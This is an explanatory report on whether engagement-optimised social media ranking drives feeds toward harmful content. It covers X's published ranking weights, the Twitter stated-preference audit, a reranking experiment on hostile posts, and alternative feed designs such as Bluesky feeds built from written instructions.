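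These studies provide less evidence about drift because they compare the average contents of two feeds, and a ranked feed can be more hostile than a chronological one from the first day without getting any worse. The closest evidence of gradual change comes from the accounts that people followed during the X experiment, but the researchers classified those accounts by their politics, not by whether they were harmful.

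None of the three studies counted false health claims separately. Some of the untrustworthy content on Facebook must have concerned health, since the experiment took place during the pandemic, but the published categories were designed for an election. The results on hostility are a poor guide to health misinformation, because a false claim about a cancer cure can be polite and reassuring. A chronological feed would rarely show such a claim to someone whose friends and followed accounts never post about health, but it would include every post from a wellness influencer the user follows, even one who posts 20 times a day.

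## Ranking models trained on something other than engagement

A chronological feed removes both the learned ranking model and the engagement objective, so comparing it with a ranked feed can't show which one causes any drift toward harmful content. Separating their effects requires changing one and keeping the other. Facebook came close to this when it stopped rewarding posts for angry reactions but kept predicting how people would respond to each post.

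X gives outsiders a clearer view of how the two parts fit together. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to publish parts of its recommendation code. The researchers in that article thought the first release of 2026 was of little use to them, but X has since published much more.

### The weights in X's formula

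In the documentation for its ranking code, X (2026) describes a transformer adapted from Grok-1, an xAI language model. Engineers used to design many of the inputs to such systems by hand, such as a count of how often a person had liked one author's posts. X claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". The transformer instead uses the person's past likes, replies and other actions to estimate the probability of each possible response to a new post. X then combines these probabilities in a weighted sum.

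X's staff still choose the weights, which the company published on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending the post in a private message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing by the ordinary button | 2 |
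| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Every positive weight here rewards some form of engagement, so X has replaced the model but kept the same kind of objective. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions in all. One is how long the person will spend on the post, and each predicted second adds 0.004 points.

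The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post already has. People were therefore wrong to claim, after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234/0.5). A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the ranking.

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The photo scores (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.002 × 5) = 0.06. A provocative political post with a 2% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a "Not interested" scores 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.043 = 0.067, so it ranks above the photo. If the chance of a "Not interested" doubles to 0.2%, the post's score drops to 0.024 and it falls well below the photo. The negative weights can therefore work well against posts that people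 openly reject.

They do much less against a false claim that people welcome. If a worried person has a 1% chance of copying the link to a post about a bogus cancer remedy to send to a relative, that chance alone adds 0.2 points to the post's score, about three times the political post's total score. Nobody in this example presses "Not interested", so the formula doesn't lower the remedy post's score. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's.

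X now gives replies less weight relative to reposts than it did in 2023. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the formula Twitter published that year, compared with five reposts now. For original posts by people who follow each other, though, JOPR finds that a bonus raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20. Like Facebook's closeness factors, the bonus favours conversation between people who know each other.

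The release still leaves out what outsiders would most need to measure harm. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop people from getting around them. The code comes with synthetic data, not real users' records. Outsiders can therefore see what X rewards but can't work out how often a real person's feed contains false health claims.

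### Better predictions of the same quantity

In October 2026 Elon Musk announced two more models for X, one to predict viewing time more accurately and one to find posts that people will read to the end. Viewing time is a form of engagement, though Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents the change as a move away from familiar engagement signals such as likes and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't said that it will remove any existing signals or how much the new predictions will count.

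A more accurate prediction of viewing time could make a feed either safer or more harmful. The earlier toy example, in which 1% of a feed is harmful and each round resets the mix according to attention, can show why. Suppose 5% of people spend 20% longer on harmful items than on others, and the remaining 95% spend 5% less time on them. A crude model uses only the average response, which is 3.75% less time, while a precise model learns how each person responds.

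| Group | Harmful share after 30 rounds, crude model | Harmful share after 30 rounds, precise model |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% who linger | 0.3% | 71% |
| The other 95% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Everyone, on average | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The precise model slightly improves most people's feeds but makes a few people's much worse. Both columns use the same objective, so the harm in this example requires both an objective that rewards lingering and a model precise enough to identify the people who linger on harmful items. If nobody lingered on those items, the precise model would remove them faster. Precise prediction would produce a gap like the one between the feeds of people with eating disorders and those of healthy people, though other things could too.

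Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the ranked feed, which is good evidence of a gap between engagement and values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which describes the study, also claims that the smarter the algorithm gets at reading behaviour, "the further it drifts from what you actually care about". The study doesn't establish that, because testing whether better prediction widens the gap would require at least two models of different accuracy.

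### Three timelines for the same Twitter users

Smitha Milli and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of changing the ranking objective in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023.

Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and any hostility to the author's opponents.

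The researchers built a third timeline from the answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The stated-preference timeline contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. If someone said yes to eight tweets, was indifferent to seven and said no to five, their timeline would contain the eight and two of the seven chosen at random.

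The figures below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement-ranked timeline, compared with chronological | Stated-preference timeline, compared with engagement-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | Lower |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | Lower |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | Lower |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | Lower |
| Readers' view of the other party | −0.17 | No significant difference |

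The difference in anger was largest among political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations. Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (+0.06), and they wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the service, so time spent was a poor guide to what these users said they wanted from political content. The model of impulsive and reflective selves allows for this gap between behavior and stated preference.

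A reader who dislikes a tweet may also be more likely to call it angry, which would make the stated-preference timeline seem less angry than it is. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 label the tweets separately, and its labels gave similar results.

The drawback was that the stated-preference timeline became less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

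As one remedy, Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties between tweets by choosing those without hostility to opponents instead of choosing at random. In the example above, this would affect only the last two places, but across the sample it greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

The researchers built the third timeline from the person's own answers about every tweet, so it needed no learned model. This was a best case, because a platform would have to predict the answers for millions of posts the person had never rated, and it would make mistakes. But the test was harsh in another respect, since the timeline could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed.

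Part of the fall in anger would also have occurred regardless of how people answered. About half of the available tweets came from the chronological timeline, so even ten drawn at random would have been less angry than the ten ranked by engagement.

### Moving hostile posts down a real feed

A platform could also keep its engagement predictions and add a penalty for a particular kind of content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X without the company's help, using a browser extension that reordered the For You feed as people opened it.

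The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, before the American presidential election, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. The extension only recorded their feeds for the first three days, then changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the next seven. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

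In one trial, the extension moved all hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel trial, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match each participant's politics. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder.

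Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. That is a lot for one week, but the estimates are uncertain. The first change could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody measured whether it lasted. Anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but surveys after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so it is less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

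The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect on attitudes, even after three months. Removing hostile posts seems to affect attitudes more than reordering the whole feed.

The paper reports no significant effect on engagement and suggests that a platform could make this change at little commercial cost, but the figures make that less certain. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These are relative falls of 16% and 38%. In the other trial, both rates were higher with more hostile posts. Chance could explain all of these differences, but a company that saw falls of this size in a test on millions of users would care a great deal. Zuckerberg had refused to launch a change to Facebook's ranking that would materially reduce interactions.

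In the experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement objective could therefore increase the hostility in a feed by favouring politics, without favouring hostility itself, because a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile.

### Surveys, buttons and quality scores

Platforms already use some signals other than engagement, and *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes two main types. A platform can train a model to recognise low-quality content, as YouTube did to push down sensationalist, tabloid-like videos. It can also ask some users whether an item was worth their time, or whether they are getting too much clickbait, and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. According to JOPR, X's code also reserves position 12 in the feed for a survey.

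The "Not interested" button is a third source, and X weights it heavily. Twitter's 2023 formula did too, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort. Antipov reports that on X, one person's rejection of a post mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. This protects posts from organised complaint campaigns, but it also means a false claim can keep circulating in a group that likes it, however many outsiders object.

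X's code gives a "Not interested" click a weight of −43.2, but it doesn't show how much harmful material the button keeps out of feeds. Outsiders can't check the result YouTube published for its 2019 changes, and Facebook's 2018 user surveys became public only through a leak.

The effect of ranking on use is better documented, and it helps explain why platforms hesitate to change how they rank posts. El Malki and colleagues cite a group of Twitter users whom the company kept on chronological timelines for years. By November 2021, these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment reduced time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These figures don't measure how ranking by satisfaction would affect use, since chronological feeds aren't designed to satisfy users.

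### Feeds built from written instructions

*Bonsai* describes a system that builds feeds from descriptions in ordinary language, such as "thoughtful posts about climate policy, no arguments". It works on Bluesky, which allows outsiders to build feeds. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include and exclude, all of which the user can edit. The system collects posts from those sources and uses a language model to score each one against the rules. It then ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and the user chooses how much each factor counts.

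Ranking posts by a user's written instructions removes the route to drift that worries the European Commission in TikTok's case. Lingering on an upsetting post doesn't change the instructions, so it shouldn't bring more posts like it. If the ranking also considers popularity, other people's engagement can affect it, but only as much as the user allows.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried the system in a study lasting several weeks. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it tiring. Their comments suggested combining written aims with engagement ranking. Fifteen volunteers willing to design their own feeds are not typical users, and the study had no comparison group using an ordinary feed, so it is stronger evidence that such feeds are feasible than that they reduce harm.

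Ranking posts by aims that users write also leaves part of the earlier problem unsolved. Someone who asks for posts about recovering from an eating disorder could still receive some that reinforce the illness, as happens on TikTok. To prevent this, the person would have to think of excluding such posts, and the language model would have to recognise them.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that requires less effort from users. Instead of writing instructions, they set how much weight to give values from the same psychological theory that Epstein and colleagues used, and a model ranks posts by the values they express. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' own values and differed substantially from their engagement-driven feeds. These feeds can still include harmful posts, such as one that expresses care for family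 but gives false advice about vaccinating children.

### Problems with asking people

Platforms have far fewer survey answers than engagement data. Someone who sees 200 posts a day and answers one survey question a week rates one post in 1,400, while the platform records a viewing time for every post. It must therefore predict nearly all of a person's answers, probably from their behaviour and from the answers of people who behave similarly. This means that much of the evidence behind a model that predicts survey answers is still engagement. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. If anxious teenagers rarely respond, a model trained on other people's answers could be least accurate for them, even though their feeds matter most.

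Most surveys also ask about one post at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first, but they judged feeds as a whole, weighing the balance of views as well as individual posts. Surveys about single posts may therefore not prevent drift, because a person might honestly say that each of 30 diet videos was worth watching and still be alarmed to learn that they had watched 30 in a day.

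Users can also be satisfied with inaccurate content. On Amazon, sorting vaccine search results by customer reviews favoured misinformation. Ranking by stated preference could promote a false but reassuring claim about a disease more reliably than ranking by comments, since people often comment to object.

A feed can also change people's survey answers, as it did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues. A survey taken after six months would measure only their later tastes. A partial solution would be to ask people in January what they want their feed to look like in June, then compare the June feed with their answers, though people are also entitled to change their minds.

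A penalty for harmful content avoids some of these problems but requires someone to define harm. The eight attitudes in the X experiment include opposition to cooperation between parties and biased evaluation of politicised facts. Many people would regard the first as an ordinary political opinion, and each party would accuse the other of the second. Requiring at least four of the eight makes the definition stricter, but the threshold is still the researchers' choice. Health misinformation may be easier to define because claims can be checked against medical evidence, but classifiers in the audits of YouTube and TikTok still made enough mistakes that a penalty applied to millions of posts would hide some accurate ones.

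### Weeks under two objectives

Short trials don't measure how the whole system adapts. Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts that X had already selected, while X's model, trained on everyone else's behaviour, stayed the same. A platform that changed its objective for all users would collect different data and train its next model on them. If the feed promoted posts that people called worthwhile, some creators would make better posts, while others would learn to make posts that merely feel worthwhile. Both responses could take months to appear.

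Neither Milli and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues compared the growth of harmful content under two ranking objectives over several weeks. The Twitter audit captured each pair of timelines at one moment, and the X experiment changed feeds for only seven days. The seven-week experiment on X didn't label posts by harm. The eight-week Bluesky experiment comes closest to this comparison, because it ran feeds with different objectives on the same platform over the same weeks. But it reported lower exposure to toxic posts, not a difference in how that exposure grew.

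A direct test would randomly assign users to four groups, one for each combination of ranking model (older or newer) and objective (engagement or survey). Researchers would measure the share of harmful content in each group's feeds every week. If that share started at 1% in every group and rose to 3% only in the two engagement groups, the objective would be the cause. If it rose only in the group with the newer model and the engagement objective, better prediction would be part of the cause, as in the toy example with the precise model. Each group would need its own copy of the model, retrained only on that group's behaviour, because a shared model would keep learning from people whose feeds still maximised engagement.
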